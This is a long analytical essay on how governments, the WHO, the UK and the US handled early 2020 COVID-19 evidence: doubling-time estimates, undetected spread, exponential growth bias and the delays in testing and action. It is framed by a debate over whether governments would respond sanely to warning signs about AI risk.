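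Kulveit's hope depends mostly on advisers. He thought that someone who became the US president's main adviser when the situation turned really weird could usually make the response moderately sane, if the president followed their advice closely. He based this partly on his own experience of working with governments, which he did not expect others to take on trust. Another of his examples suggests that good advice may take a long time to be understood. He and his colleagues had made an educational game about epidemics, and some policymakers told them it had finally helped them understand exponential growth a year into the pandemic.

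Others questioned whether Australia belonged on Kulveit's list, because it kept strict measures long after some of them thought the harms outweighed the benefits. If its government would have locked down however much harm it did, its early success came from a fixed policy that happened to suit this virus. Kulveit replied that he had meant only the early response, and that almost every country made mistakes later. His reply addresses Australia's later record, but not how its ministers reached their first decisions.

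The argument also depends on how many governments have to respond well. Taiwan could protect its people behind a closed border while other countries failed. If dangerous AI cannot be kept out that way, several governments would have to succeed together. If three governments each had an independent 16% chance of success, all three would succeed about 0.4% of the time. But governments do not act independently. Kulveit observed that the median government responds to a new crisis by copying others. Copying helped spread inaction in February, but it could also spread a good policy once a few governments had adopted it.

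### Other threats that governments have handled

In 2022, Soares argued that a warning shot probably would not make governments act much more sensibly on AI. In early 2021, he had advised people in the effective altruism movement to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. He reasoned that if they could not get the world to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had cost trillions of dollars, they would not get it to coordinate on AI, where much stronger economic forces oppose restraint. By his account, they had achieved "approximately nothing". A British participant in the discussion had drawn the opposite lesson from the pandemic, that influencing policy was easy and too few people were trying.

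One commenter thought that Soares had started by assuming that governments act rationally and then called them hopeless when they did not. The commenter pointed to cases in which governments had taken sensible, or at least strong, action:

- the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001;
- the repair of the Y2K bug, which threatened computers that stored years as two digits;
- the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states to secure and dismantle their nuclear weapons;
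- the tracking of asteroids that might hit the Earth.

These cases are not equally good precedents for AI. The Y2K bug had a fixed deadline and a known repair, and no large industry profits from asteroids. The response to the 2001 attacks was strong but may not have been sensible. Nunn-Lugar is the closest match, because it required former enemies to cooperate over a dangerous technology. The commenter said that results depend on factors such as whether the threat could affect decision-makers personally, whether they already have workable options, and whether the harm arrives at a definite moment. AI may not meet those conditions.

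A defender of Soares replied that AI is a much harder problem than any of these, so relying on governments means expecting at least one of them to perform better than any government ever has. The only viable counterargument Kokotajlo knew of was that governments are so large and varied that they can manage a hard task while failing at an easier one. On that view, he wrote, there might be a 10% chance of getting the government to behave sanely on AI, despite its record on pandemics. This is true only if governments' competence depends loosely on the difficulty of the task, and one pandemic is not enough evidence to settle whether it does.

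The estimate depends heavily on which cases are counted. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives the chance of success as (s + 1) / (n + 2) after s successes in n cases. The commenter's four successes, with COVID-19 added as a failure, give 5/7, or 71%. Another comment on Schubert's post listed four disasters that people failed to avert despite having time to act: the outbreak of the First World War, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. Adding these failures lowers the estimate to 5/11, or 45%. Neither figure is a serious forecast, since people chose the cases to make a point. Another reader suggested collecting a representative sample of past warnings and checking how each one turned out, but admitted that this would be hard to do.

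## How visible the exponential was in early 2020

The pessimists' argument starts from the claim that the threat was visible by the end of January 2020. By then, a government could know that an epidemic was growing exponentially in Wuhan without knowing whether the virus was spreading in its own cities, or how quickly. Evidence on those questions arrived weeks apart, and epidemiologists only later drew much of the curve that now looks clear.

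### What the case counts missed

Medical Xpress (2020) reported that on 31 January China had just over 9,700 confirmed cases, nearly 6,000 of them in Hubei, the province around Wuhan. The same day, Wu, Leung and Leung (2020), in *Nowcasting and forecasting potential domestic and international spread of COVID-2019*, estimated that about 75,800 people in Wuhan alone had caught the virus by 25 January. The range was wide, from 37,000 to 130,000, because the Hong Kong team had inferred the figure from a model of how the virus spread between Chinese cities. Avian Flu Diary (2020), a blog, noted that Gabriel Leung had already given a figure of 44,000 at a press conference four days before the paper came out.

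The team explained that infections take time to appear in official figures and that many infected people never need a doctor. Other researchers also estimated that the official figures missed most infections. *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* estimates that China identified 5% of infections in Wuhan between 1 and 22 January, and *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence*, from the end of March, cites two estimates of about 9% for the city.

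Outside China, another reason for the low counts was that laboratories could run few tests, so health authorities kept them mostly for people who had travelled to affected areas or met a known case. The United States did this until 27 February, while a faulty test kit held back its laboratories, and Sweden also aimed its tests at returning travellers. Such testing finds imported cases but rarely detects infections passed between residents, so a short list of cases, all with links to China, provided little evidence about local spread.

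Hospitals and clinics did not raise the alarm either. *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*, an account by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that systems tracking respiratory illness in many parts of the country, including Seattle, showed no unusual trend in the early weeks, because it was flu season and influenza accounted for most of the illness. When Santa Clara County in California tested patients at four urgent care centres between 5 and 14 March, about 8% of those with respiratory symptoms had the new virus.

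### What one death implies

Deaths are harder to overlook than mild illness, but they come late. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, collected 140 case reports, nearly all from China and dated 15 to 30 January. They estimated that, on average, symptoms begin 4.2 days after infection and fatal cases end in death 16.1 days after symptoms begin. The average delay from infection to death is therefore about 20 days.

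Suppose that 1% of infected people die. One death then implies that about 100 people caught the virus some 20 days earlier. If infections double every three days, they have since doubled 6.7 times and grown about a hundredfold, so on the day of the first death the country has about 10,000 infections. If the lag is 23 days, it has about 20,000. In general,

infections now = (deaths / fatality ratio) × 2^(lag / doubling time)

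The next table applies this to a single death, with a fatality ratio of 1%.

| Doubling time | Infections now, 20-day lag | Infections now, 23-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 days | 32,000 | 77,000 |
| 3 days | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 6.4 days | 870 | 1,200 |
| 7.4 days | 650 | 860 |

This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude. A first death can happen early by chance. If only 20 people caught the virus three weeks ago, there is an 18% chance that at least one has died. The time from infection to death also varies between patients. In a growing epidemic, recent infections outnumber old ones, so people who die quickly account for a large share of the early deaths. If half of fatal cases died after 14 days and half after 26, the average would still be 20 days, but one death would imply about 4,800 current infections instead of 10,000. Someone also has to recognise the death as COVID-19,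 which was unlikely if the patient had never travelled.

Even so, a government that had one unexplained local death in February or March and believed in the three-day doubling time had good reason to assume thousands of infections. At the rates in the last two rows, it would have assumed about 650 to 1,200 and might reasonably have hoped to trace them.

### A week or three days

The published estimates of the epidemic's growth were the slower ones. On 29 January, *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan, China, of Novel Coronavirus–Infected Pneumonia* (Li et al., 2020) described the city's first 425 confirmed cases and estimated that the epidemic had doubled every 7.4 days in its early stages, with a reproduction number of 2.2. Two days later, Wu and colleagues published an estimated doubling time of 6.4 days.

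A hundred infections on 1 February would grow to about 3,500 by 10 March if they doubled every 7.4 days, and to about 650,000 if they doubled every three days.

Sanche and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained why the first estimates of the growth rate were too low. Some relied on cases from before 4 January, when doctors were barely looking for the disease, chance had a large effect, and people may still have been catching the virus from animals. Others relied on the few infected travellers found abroad, and such small numbers left a lot of room for error. The Los Alamos team worked without Wuhan's own case counts. They inferred the growth rate from the date the first known infected traveller reached each of 26 other provinces, combined with mobile-phone data on journeys out of Wuhan, and estimated a doubling time of 2.4 days.

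A second model, which used daily counts of imported cases, gave almost the same result. The team also tried 23 assumptions about how many cases the provinces had missed, and the lowest growth rate they produced was 21% a day, a doubling time of 3.3 days. Death counts in Hubei, which depend less on testing, rose by 22–27% a day in late January. The agreement between these different kinds of data is the best reason to prefer the faster figure. The size of the outbreak was less certain. The team estimated 18,700 infections in Wuhan on 23 January, far below the Hong Kong estimate for two days later.

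Cases also grew quickly in Europe. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) found that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every three days on average (range 2.2 to 4.3 days) before governments intervened. Italian hospital and intensive care admissions doubled every two to three days. The researchers first reported these results in 2020.

Pellis and colleagues explained why the counts were still usable. If a country detects a constant share of its infections, even just 3%, its confirmed total doubles as fast as the true total, so the counts show the epidemic's growth rate even though they understate its size. The trend can mislead when the detected share changes, for example when a country starts testing much more widely, but the researchers thought such changes would distort the data for only a few days and would not do so in the same way everywhere.

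They also criticised the attention officials paid to the reproduction number, which most official sources put at 2 to 3. That range was fairly accurate, but the reproduction number gives only the share of transmission a country must prevent, not how soon it must do so. Li and colleagues had obtained 2.2 by combining slow growth with the long intervals between infections seen in SARS. An epidemic that grew more than twice as fast, with shorter intervals, could have the same reproduction number.

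By the end of March, estimates of the doubling time still disagreed. The systematic review found 6.4 to 7.4 days in three published studies and 2.9 to 4.6 days in two preprints, which had not yet passed peer review. Anyone who trusted only peer-reviewed work in February would have used a growth rate less than half the true one, and Britain's official advisers also used too slow a rate for a time.

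### Undetected spread in Europe and the United States

While testing focused on travellers, the virus was already spreading between residents. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed one such outbreak from the genomes of 455 virus samples collected there by 15 March. The virus picks up about two mutations a month, so the differences between samples show roughly when they last shared an ancestor. The team found that 84% of the samples belonged to one closely related group, which had probably come from China in a single introduction. They dated the group's common ancestor to about 2 February, with a plausible range of 22 January to 10 February, and estimated that the outbreak doubled every 3.4 days.

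Washington's first known local case without a travel link came to light on 28 February. By then the virus had been circulating around Seattle for three to six weeks. Health authorities across the United States reported 59 cases between 19 January and 27 February, each in someone who had travelled or been in contact with a known patient.

Wider testing would have helped, but perhaps less in early February than critics of these rules suppose. The same study drew on the Seattle Flu Study, which had collected swabs from people with respiratory illness all winter. None of its 5,270 samples from before 21 February contained the virus, but about 1.1% of samples on 1 March did. Working back from that share at a doubling time of 3.4 days gives about one positive sample in 5,400 on 10 February. A health department testing everybody with a cough would have needed thousands of tests to find one case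 then, but only a few hundred by the last week of February.

Officials used the evidence once they had it. Researchers sequenced the first local case on 29 February and immediately shared the result with public health agencies. Seattle and Washington state quickly introduced distancing policies, and the authorities changed the testing rules to include people who had not travelled. This supports the view that missing information caused some of the delay. However, Washington is only one state, and it had an unusually good local flu research project.

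Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, estimated when local transmission began in 30 European countries and the mainland United States. They ran a global model of travel and infection 200,000 times and kept the runs that matched the cases China had exported early on. They took the start to be the first day with at least ten new local infections, since an outbreak of that size rarely dies out by chance. California probably reached this point in the week of 19 January and New York in the week of 2 February. Italy, the United Kingdom, Germany and France reached it around the end of January.

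One simulation study estimated that by 8 March, health authorities had detected about 9 in every 1,000 infections in the United States (uncertainty range 1 to 35) and 35 in every 1,000 in Europe (4 to 90). The uncertainty is large and the numbers are simulated, but the model's ranking of places by infections in that week agreed well with the ranking by reported cases, and other researchers had found similar detection rates with different methods.

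The model also shows why travel rules aimed at China stopped being useful. Arrivals from mainland China may have seeded the first outbreaks in January, but after the restrictions of late January most infected travellers came from elsewhere. Through April, 84% of introductions into Spain and 69% of those into Italy came from within Europe. Governments that restricted travel from a country only after it confirmed local transmission usually acted too late, because the virus had spread abroad weeks earlier.

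### Exponential growth bias

Falkovich blamed the slow public reaction partly on exponential growth bias, which psychologists tested during the first wave. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) put three questions to 227 Swiss university students on 25 and 26 March 2020. They excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering, and most participants studied subjects such as law, medicine and architecture. In the main scenario, a country has 974 infections, and participants had to guess the number in 30 days without a calculator. Half read that infections grow by 26% a day, and the others read that infections double every three days, which is the same rate.

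| Question | Correct answer | Median guess, given a daily growth rate | Median guess, given a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Infections avoided by slowing growth from the fast rate to the slow one | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

The doubling time helps because many people can work out in their heads that ten doublings multiply a number by roughly a thousand, whereas few can multiply by 1.26 thirty times. The epidemiologist Kucharski recommends it for the same reason in *Exponentially counterintuitive*. The number of doublings rises steadily with time, so people can think about it as they would an ordinary quantity.

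The guesses about avoided infections were the worst in both groups, and they bear most directly on policy. A government deciding whether to close schools has to judge how many infections slower growth would prevent, and the students' typical answer was 12 to 115 times too low. When asked how other participants had done, 83% of students in one group and 91% in the other expected them to guess too low, but knowing about this tendency did not correct their own answers.

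*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run with American participants in the second half of March. In one, people estimated the actual number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they rose in something close to a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

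In the next study, half the participants first read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly assume cases grow at a constant pace. Their estimates improved, and they supported social distancing more than the control group. In the last study, everyone received the current total and the doubling time, then estimated the total in 15 days. Those who had to estimate it three days at a time gave final estimates 173% higher than the others, and were again more willing to accept distancing. The article gives P-values for the change in support (0.019 and 0.024) but not its size or the number of participants, so it is hard to tell whether the warning would change many minds.

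Exponential growth forms a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies by ten, so readers can project it with less arithmetic. In April 2020, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked them to estimate the total on day 30 (*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 2021). The volunteers saw each outbreak on both an ordinary and a logarithmic axis, which ran to either 1,000 or 10,000 cases. The 10,000-case axis imitated a chart shared with a larger outbreak. Estimates were lowest when this axis was ordinary rather than logarithmic. On a chart like this in March, an early British curve plotted beside Italy's looked almost flat.

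Guesses from logarithmic graphs were about right for growth of 31% a day but fell short as growth became faster. At the three fastest rates, they were mostly more accurate only than guesses from ordinary graphs whose axis ran to 10,000. A later experiment, *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found that people misread the small marks on logarithmic axes and described the present situation less accurately, although they compared future growth better. They also overestimated growth on a logarithmic axis, while people shown an ordinary axis underestimated it.

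### Ministers with epidemiologists beside them

These experiments measure the unaided guesses of students and volunteers, but epidemiologists can compute the curve for ministers, so the bias could matter only in how ministers weigh the result. Hutzler and colleagues thought it would, arguing that politicians cannot be expected to follow scientific advice that contradicts their gut feeling. The University of Salzburg's *COVID-19. How to clearly communicate the significance of exponential growth* (2021) goes further and describes both experts and ordinary people as prone to the error. Neither claim comes from the experiment, for which the team recruited participants through social media, with no separate group of officials.

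Some evidence supports the idea that policymakers misunderstood exponential growth. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with more mathematical training also underestimated it, and some policymakers whom Kulveit met said they had grasped it only a year into the pandemic. Kucharski remembers policy debates dividing people who appreciated its implications from people who did not. Lammers and colleagues also call Donald Trump, who dwelt on the low number of early American cases, a striking example of this error. But a president may play down an epidemic to protect the economy or his chances of re-election, so Trump's public remarks don't establish that he misunderstood its growth.

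The advice itself was often wrong, and better intuition among ministers would not have fixed that. The law students were asked to project 974 infections 30 days ahead, and the correct answer was a million. Those who saw a daily growth rate guessed 15,000. An adviser who calculated perfectly from the best-known published estimate, January's 7.4-day doubling time, would have answered about 16,000.

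Exponential growth bias probably affected the public, whose consent leaders needed, more than it affected official forecasts. Nobody has tested ministers for the bias, but it may also explain why they undervalued early measures, since the students did worst when asked what a measure would achieve.

### What was knowable on three dates

By 31 January a government could have known that the virus passed between people, that Wuhan had far more infections than confirmed cases and that the outbreak was spreading beyond the city. Wu and colleagues inferred that epidemics were already growing exponentially in several large Chinese cities, one to two weeks behind Wuhan. At a fatality ratio of 1%, China's 213 deaths imply roughly 10,000 to 21,000 infections by about 11 January, depending on how much the time from infection to death varied. Running Wu and colleagues' model backwards gives about 17,000,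 while Sanche and colleagues estimated only 4,100 a week later. Either figure justified buying masks and building up laboratories. No data available on 31 January could have shown an outbreak in London or Milan, and the published doubling times suggested that governments had months to prepare when they had only weeks.

By 24 February the case for expecting an epidemic at home was strong. Italy's outbreak, which had led to local lockdowns and university closures in the north over the previous two days, showed that the virus could spread unnoticed in a rich country with good hospitals. Osterholm and Olshaker wrote that day about transmission without symptoms. The public data from which Sanche and colleagues derived a doubling time of two to three days had been available since the end of January, so a capable team could have found the faster rate. Davis and colleagues later judged that London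 and New York very likely had local outbreaks by 21 February, but at the time this was an inference from Italy's experience, with no local cases to confirm it. American testing rules had until then specified travel to China. Investors had the same public information and money at stake, yet earlier in the month share prices had stood at the record Falkovich noted.

Local growth became measurable soon afterwards. Pellis and colleagues needed about nine days of data after a country's twentieth confirmed case to estimate its growth. Britain passed 20 cases in the last week of February, so it could have estimated its own doubling time by about 9 March. By then Italy had 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths. At a fatality ratio of 1%, those deaths imply that between 17,000 and 37,000 Italians had caught the virus by about 18 February, before the first local lockdown.

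On 10 March, a government knew the growth rate, had Italy's example and had good grounds for thinking that it had detected only a few per cent of its infections. Pellis and colleagues found that cases in both Britain and Italy kept growing at the old rate for about nine days after the first national measure. People who were already infected took that long to fall ill and reach a hospital. The effect of a measure that began on 10 March would not have shown in the figures until about 19 March, when daily cases could have been eight times higher.

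## What the WHO, the UK and the US did with February 2020

Most governments did little with the evidence they had by 31 January 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which presented its findings on 12 May 2021, called February 2020 a lost month. Baroness Hallett, who chairs Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, used the same words in November 2025.

The WHO, the United Kingdom and the United States lost February 2020 for different reasons. The WHO could warn governments but had no power to make them act. British ministers could act, but they relied on a plan for a different disease and on advisers who underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. American officials declared an emergency on 31 January, but for most of February they had too few working tests to find out where the virus was.

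### The WHO and its single alarm

The WHO heard about the outbreak quickly. On 31 December its China office saw the notice from Wuhan's health commission, a system that scans public sources picked up a translated news story, and Taiwan's disease control agency emailed the WHO to ask about Chinese media reports. By 5 January the WHO had asked China to verify the reports and had alerted every government.

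The WHO then depended on China, and the International Health Regulations limited what it could do. Governments revised this treaty in 2005, after SARS. The revised rules oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks, but they also require the WHO to verify information step by step, protect its confidentiality and discourage unnecessary interference with travel and trade. Chinese officials briefed the WHO on 3, 11 and 16 January. A WHO team first visited Wuhan on 20 January, the day Chinese television confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

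Meanwhile, the WHO based its advice to governments on the balance of existing evidence, as it normally does. *COVID-19*, the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, argues that the WHO could also have told them to assume the virus was spreading between people until shown otherwise, since new respiratory infections of this type usually do. The two approaches differ most when evidence is missing, because an official following the balance of evidence would wait for transmission to be confirmed, while one taking precautions would go and look for it.

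The Panel also thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, when the emergency committee first met and split. The declaration came eight days later, a delay that seems serious because China's confirmed total grew about 17-fold between 23 and 31 January. But most governments did little for about 40 days after the declaration, until the epidemic had reached them. If they were waiting for cases at home, a declaration on 22 January would mainly have added eight days to their inaction.

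The design of the WHO's emergency declaration probably did more harm than its timing. With no intermediate level of alert, committee members who doubted the evidence had to choose between a full emergency and no alert at all. Once the director-general had declared the emergency, he had no stronger formal signal to use as the virus spread. During February, people pressed him to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word the regulations do not use. Many governments took concerted action only after he did so on 11 March. The word's effect may be overstated, because by then many of those governments also had widespread cases at home or hospitals filling up.

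Governments also had instructions. When the committee recommended the declaration, it wrote that it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted distancing. In early February the director-general warned that deliveries of masks and protective suits were running four to six months late, so a health ministry that ordered that week could expect delivery between June and August. Every week of waiting made the shortage worse, and by March manufacturers could meet only about 60% of demand.

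The WHO failed mainly because it lacked authority, and its defence is that it followed the rules its members had written. The Panel accepts much of this. It credits the WHO with spreading the first alert quickly and says the regulations are conservative and constrain rapid action. The WHO's director-general had chosen the Panel's two chairs, which is a reason to be careful with its conclusion that governments deserve most of the blame. But the Panel did criticise the WHO over both the PHEIC and transmission between people, and the governments' inaction after 30 January is documented.

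The Panel gives two reasons for that inaction. Most governments did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it. They were also unsure how bad the virus would be, and waiting seemed less burdensome than concerted action. Better information might have fixed the first problem but would have done less about the second, because governments had put off less expensive preparations for years, when they were under much less pressure. Since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions had made recommendations on pandemic preparedness in 16 reports, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations.

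### Britain: the wrong plan and the wrong growth rate

*Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, 2025) examines the decisions of the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Hallett called their response "too little, too late" in an accompanying statement, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. In her view, the warning signs were there once scientists knew that the virus had left China and that China had many more serious cases than it was reporting. The response should then have sped up, but it did not.

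Ministers were slow partly because they believed the country was ready. The Department of Health and Social Care gave them assurances that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* calls misleading, and the devolved governments relied too much on London. Britain's pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was designed for influenza. In her first report, Baroness Hallett judged that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" with an outdated and untested strategy, according to the BBC's *What else did Baroness Hallett say?*

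The choice of disease matters because influenza usually spreads too fast for health workers to trace each patient's contacts, so planners concentrate on treating the sick and coping with the wave. Containing a coronavirus depends much more on testing and tracing. Hallett says that flawed planning left Britain with a test and trace system that could not cope with a pandemic, and that this made a lockdown more likely. None of the four governments had planned for a lockdown.

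The government should have discovered this in COBR, its emergency committee, which the prime minister usually chairs. A highly critical column in The Independent reports that Boris Johnson missed several of its meetings in February and spent 12 days of the month at Chevening, a country house that ministers use. The column also reports that Peter Openshaw of Imperial College, on 18 February, and John Edmunds of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, on 26 February, warned of more than 250,000 deaths if the country did not lock down.

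A different chairman might have reached the same decisions, since he would have heard the same assurances and forecasts. But a prime minister can demand that departments prove they are ready, and Hallett concluded that the crisis needed leadership from the top. All four governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. In a country of 67 million, with a fatality ratio of 1%, that means more than 500,000 deaths. Planners use such a scenario to test their preparations and do not expect it to happen, but even a 10% chance of it means an expected loss of about 50,000 lives, enough to justify checking whether the testing system worked.

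In early March the UK government published an action plan with four priorities: contain, delay, research and mitigate. Officials meant to slow the spread of the virus, and the right moment to tighten the rules depended on how soon hospitals would fill, so they needed an accurate estimate of the doubling time. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's group of outside experts, was using an estimate of about five days, when the true figure was about three.

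The next table shows what the difference meant in mid-March, assuming a fatality ratio of 1% and 20 days from infection to death. It starts from the 10 deaths that Britain had reported by 12 March. The last row instead starts from the 55 patients in intensive care on 16 March and shows the number of days until there would be 64 times as many.

| | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
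| Infections implied by 10 deaths | 16,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths expected four days later | 17 | 25 |
| Growth in infections during a week's delay | × 2.6 | × 5 |
| Days until 55 intensive care patients become 3,520 | 30 | 18 |

The slower rate therefore made the epidemic look smaller as well as less urgent. The deaths suggested that this rate was wrong. On 16 March, COBR heard that there were 35 confirmed deaths and another 20 not yet announced, which is more than either column predicts and much further from the first. Small numbers fluctuate, and hospitals report deaths in batches, so four days of data could not settle the growth rate, but they were a good reason to doubt a five-day doubling time.

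Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, offered the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) a different explanation. With only 590 reported cases and 10 deaths, he said, people could not "conceptualise" how quickly exponential growth would turn small numbers into very large ones, and this was not always easy to explain. His evidence is the nearest thing to an observation of exponential growth bias among decision-makers, though he was describing colleagues from memory more than three years later. His explanation also omits that even someone who understood exponential growth perfectly would have gone wrong with the number SAGE was using.

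Some advisers were also afraid of acting too early, partly because they worried that people would not obey strict rules, or not for long. By 16 March SAGE had agreed to base its advice on the needs of the National Health Service (NHS) and on modelling, instead of the "limited" evidence about compliance, according to extracts from the minutes that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published. This suggests that doubts about compliance had influenced the advisers before then.

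The advisers also worried about the following winter. The blog julesandjames (2023) describes them as anxious to get through the epidemic over the summer of 2020. On that view, an early and severe measure could be a mistake even if it worked, because most people would still lack immunity when the virus returned in winter, the busiest time for hospitals. The argument holds only if hospitals can cope with the summer wave. By 13 March the government's scientists knew there were several times more cases than they had estimated, and that merely slowing the spread risked overwhelming the health service.

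On 16 March COBR concluded from a model of NHS capacity that further action was necessary. The same day the government advised people to isolate if they were ill, to quarantine whole households and to keep their distance from others. The lockdown followed a week later. Hallett thinks that introducing the 16 March measures sooner might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. She also accepts an estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England.

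Accounts differ on who was responsible for that last week. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that SAGE had called for urgent and strict action from 16 March and that the government had delayed. The blog julesandjames (2023) finds nothing in the documents to support this, and notes that SAGE's minutes record the correction to a three-day doubling time only on 23 March, the day of the lockdown. If Vallance is right, ministers had good advice for a week but lacked the will to follow it, whereas if the blog is right, they acted on the day their advisers corrected the doubling time.

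Hallett's finding is closer to Vallance's account, since she says the governments had received "clear and compelling advice" by mid-March. The two accounts are partly compatible. Advisers could have wanted tougher measures on 16 March because hospitals were going to run out of beds, while still believing that this would take weeks longer than it did. Ministers who heard both messages would have had reason to act, but also reason to think they had time to see how the new advice worked first.

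Britain therefore failed to plan in February and lacked good information in early March. Whether it also lacked the will to act is mainly a question about the final week. Uncertainty, the usual defence, is a fair excuse for misjudging the growth rate, which many good researchers also got wrong. It does not excuse the failure to check the testing system or draw up plans for a lockdown, because neither required knowing how fast the virus was spreading. Hallett also called it inexcusable that all four governments repeated many of the same mistakes later in 2020, when scientists understood the virus far better and testing had improved.

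### The United States: an emergency without tests

The United States confirmed its first case on 21 January. Ten days later Alex Azar, the health secretary, declared a public health emergency, and the government restricted travel from China. This formal response came within a day of the WHO's alarm, but the president did not declare a national emergency until 13 March, 42 days later.

For most of that time officials could not tell how far the virus had spread. The CDC, the national public health agency, had developed its own test, but the kits it sent to state and local laboratories in February were faulty. Because an emergency had been declared, university and commercial laboratories needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, before they could use their own. The FDA relaxed this rule only at the end of February.

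Each of these decisions had a reason. Regulators require authorisation because a bad test can send infectious people home, and the CDC's own faulty kits showed that the danger was real. But the delays reinforced one another. Because health authorities saved their few tests for travellers and their contacts, they found few local cases, which suggested little need for more tests.

The Seattle Flu Study had no authorisation to diagnose coronavirus infections, but in late February the team tested swabs it had collected that winter for the new virus anyway and found Washington state's first known locally acquired case.

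Earlier permission would have helped this study less than the story suggests. Its samples from before 21 February all tested negative, so it might have found an infection a few days sooner, but probably not weeks. The larger loss was that hundreds of other laboratories were not testing hospital patients with unexplained pneumonia, who were much more likely to be infected than people with a cough. POGO's *The First 100 Days of the U.S. Government's COVID-19 Response*, a chronology by a watchdog group, notes that health officials discovered only in April that two people in California had died of COVID-19 in February. If infections were doubling every three days, one such death, recognised at once, would have pointed to thousands of infections.

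The majority on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) concluded that the CDC's surveillance had missed at least half of the infected people who entered the country in January and February. As a result, officials gave the public false assurances that there was no community spread. The committee majority's figure covers only infections that came from abroad. For all American infections, simulations put the detection rate at about 1% by early March.

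The Senate report also cites blood donations from nine states as evidence that the virus was circulating in the United States by mid-December 2019, but that claim needs more caution. The Panel reviewed evidence of early infections outside China and thought it still needed checking, since contaminated samples, for example, could explain some of it. A few early infections could also have died out without starting an epidemic. Genomes from Washington state suggest that the main outbreak there began around the start of February, which fits the failure to test that month better than an epidemic that began before anyone knew of the virus.

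American officials have blamed China for much of the delay. Robert Redfield, then director of the CDC, said in 6abc's *American Catastrophe*, a summary of an ABC News documentary, that he had 20 or 30 people ready to go to China in early January but they were in effect told to stand down. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said China's refusal to share a sample of the virus significantly delayed understanding of how fast it spread between people.

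This is a reasonable defence for January, since a CDC team in Wuhan might well have learned about transmission before the 20th. It is weaker for February, because by then researchers had the genome, China had confirmed that the virus spread between people, and American doctors could take samples from their own patients. Nothing that China withheld caused the fault in the CDC's kits or stopped other laboratories from using their own tests.

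The United States also had plans. In 2017 officials briefed the Trump administration on a pandemic "playbook" that the National Security Council had written under Barack Obama. It set out the questions to ask, the people to consult and the decisions to make early. According to Just Security's *Timeline of the Coronavirus Pandemic and U.S. Response*, the administration reportedly did not adopt it, and an official said in March 2020 that newer and better plans had replaced it. The Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking of countries' readiness, had placed the United States first. The Panel found that neither this index nor the other measures of preparedness it examined predicted how well countries did.

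The US response failed mainly because the country lacked capacity, and divided authority made this worse. The CDC was responsible for the national test and the FDA for everyone else's, and for several weeks neither agency's decisions made up for the other's. The longer version of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report (2022) traces the weakness to years of underfunding, staff shortages and dependence on foreign suppliers, despite repeated warnings. But more money might not have solved the problem in February, because the country had many capable laboratories that it did not allow to help.

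### The fear of a false alarm

Officials in all three places could also argue that false alarms do harm. "If you cry wolf too often, people will never pay attention," an epidemiologist says in an article that the health magazine Hep reposted. The usual example is the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which turned out milder than officials had feared, and critics accused the WHO and governments of overreacting. An official who remembered that might reasonably have wanted better evidence before alarming the public again.

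A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the threat is greater than C/L, where C is what a government loses by taking the precaution and L is the loss the precaution would prevent if the threat proved real. C includes credibility, and a government loses a lot of it by closing schools for a virus that then fades away. C is small for ordering masks because doing so attracts little attention.

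The Panel's figures show how small the cost of preparing was compared with the losses from a pandemic. In 2016 an international commission proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness worldwide. The pandemic was expected to cost the world economy $22 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2025. Preventing just 1% of that loss would have covered the extra spending for about 49 years. Even a minor outbreak can be expensive. The 185 cases of MERS in South Korea in 2015 cost the country $3.6 billion in lost tourism and response costs, four-fifths of the extra annual spending the commission proposed for the whole world.

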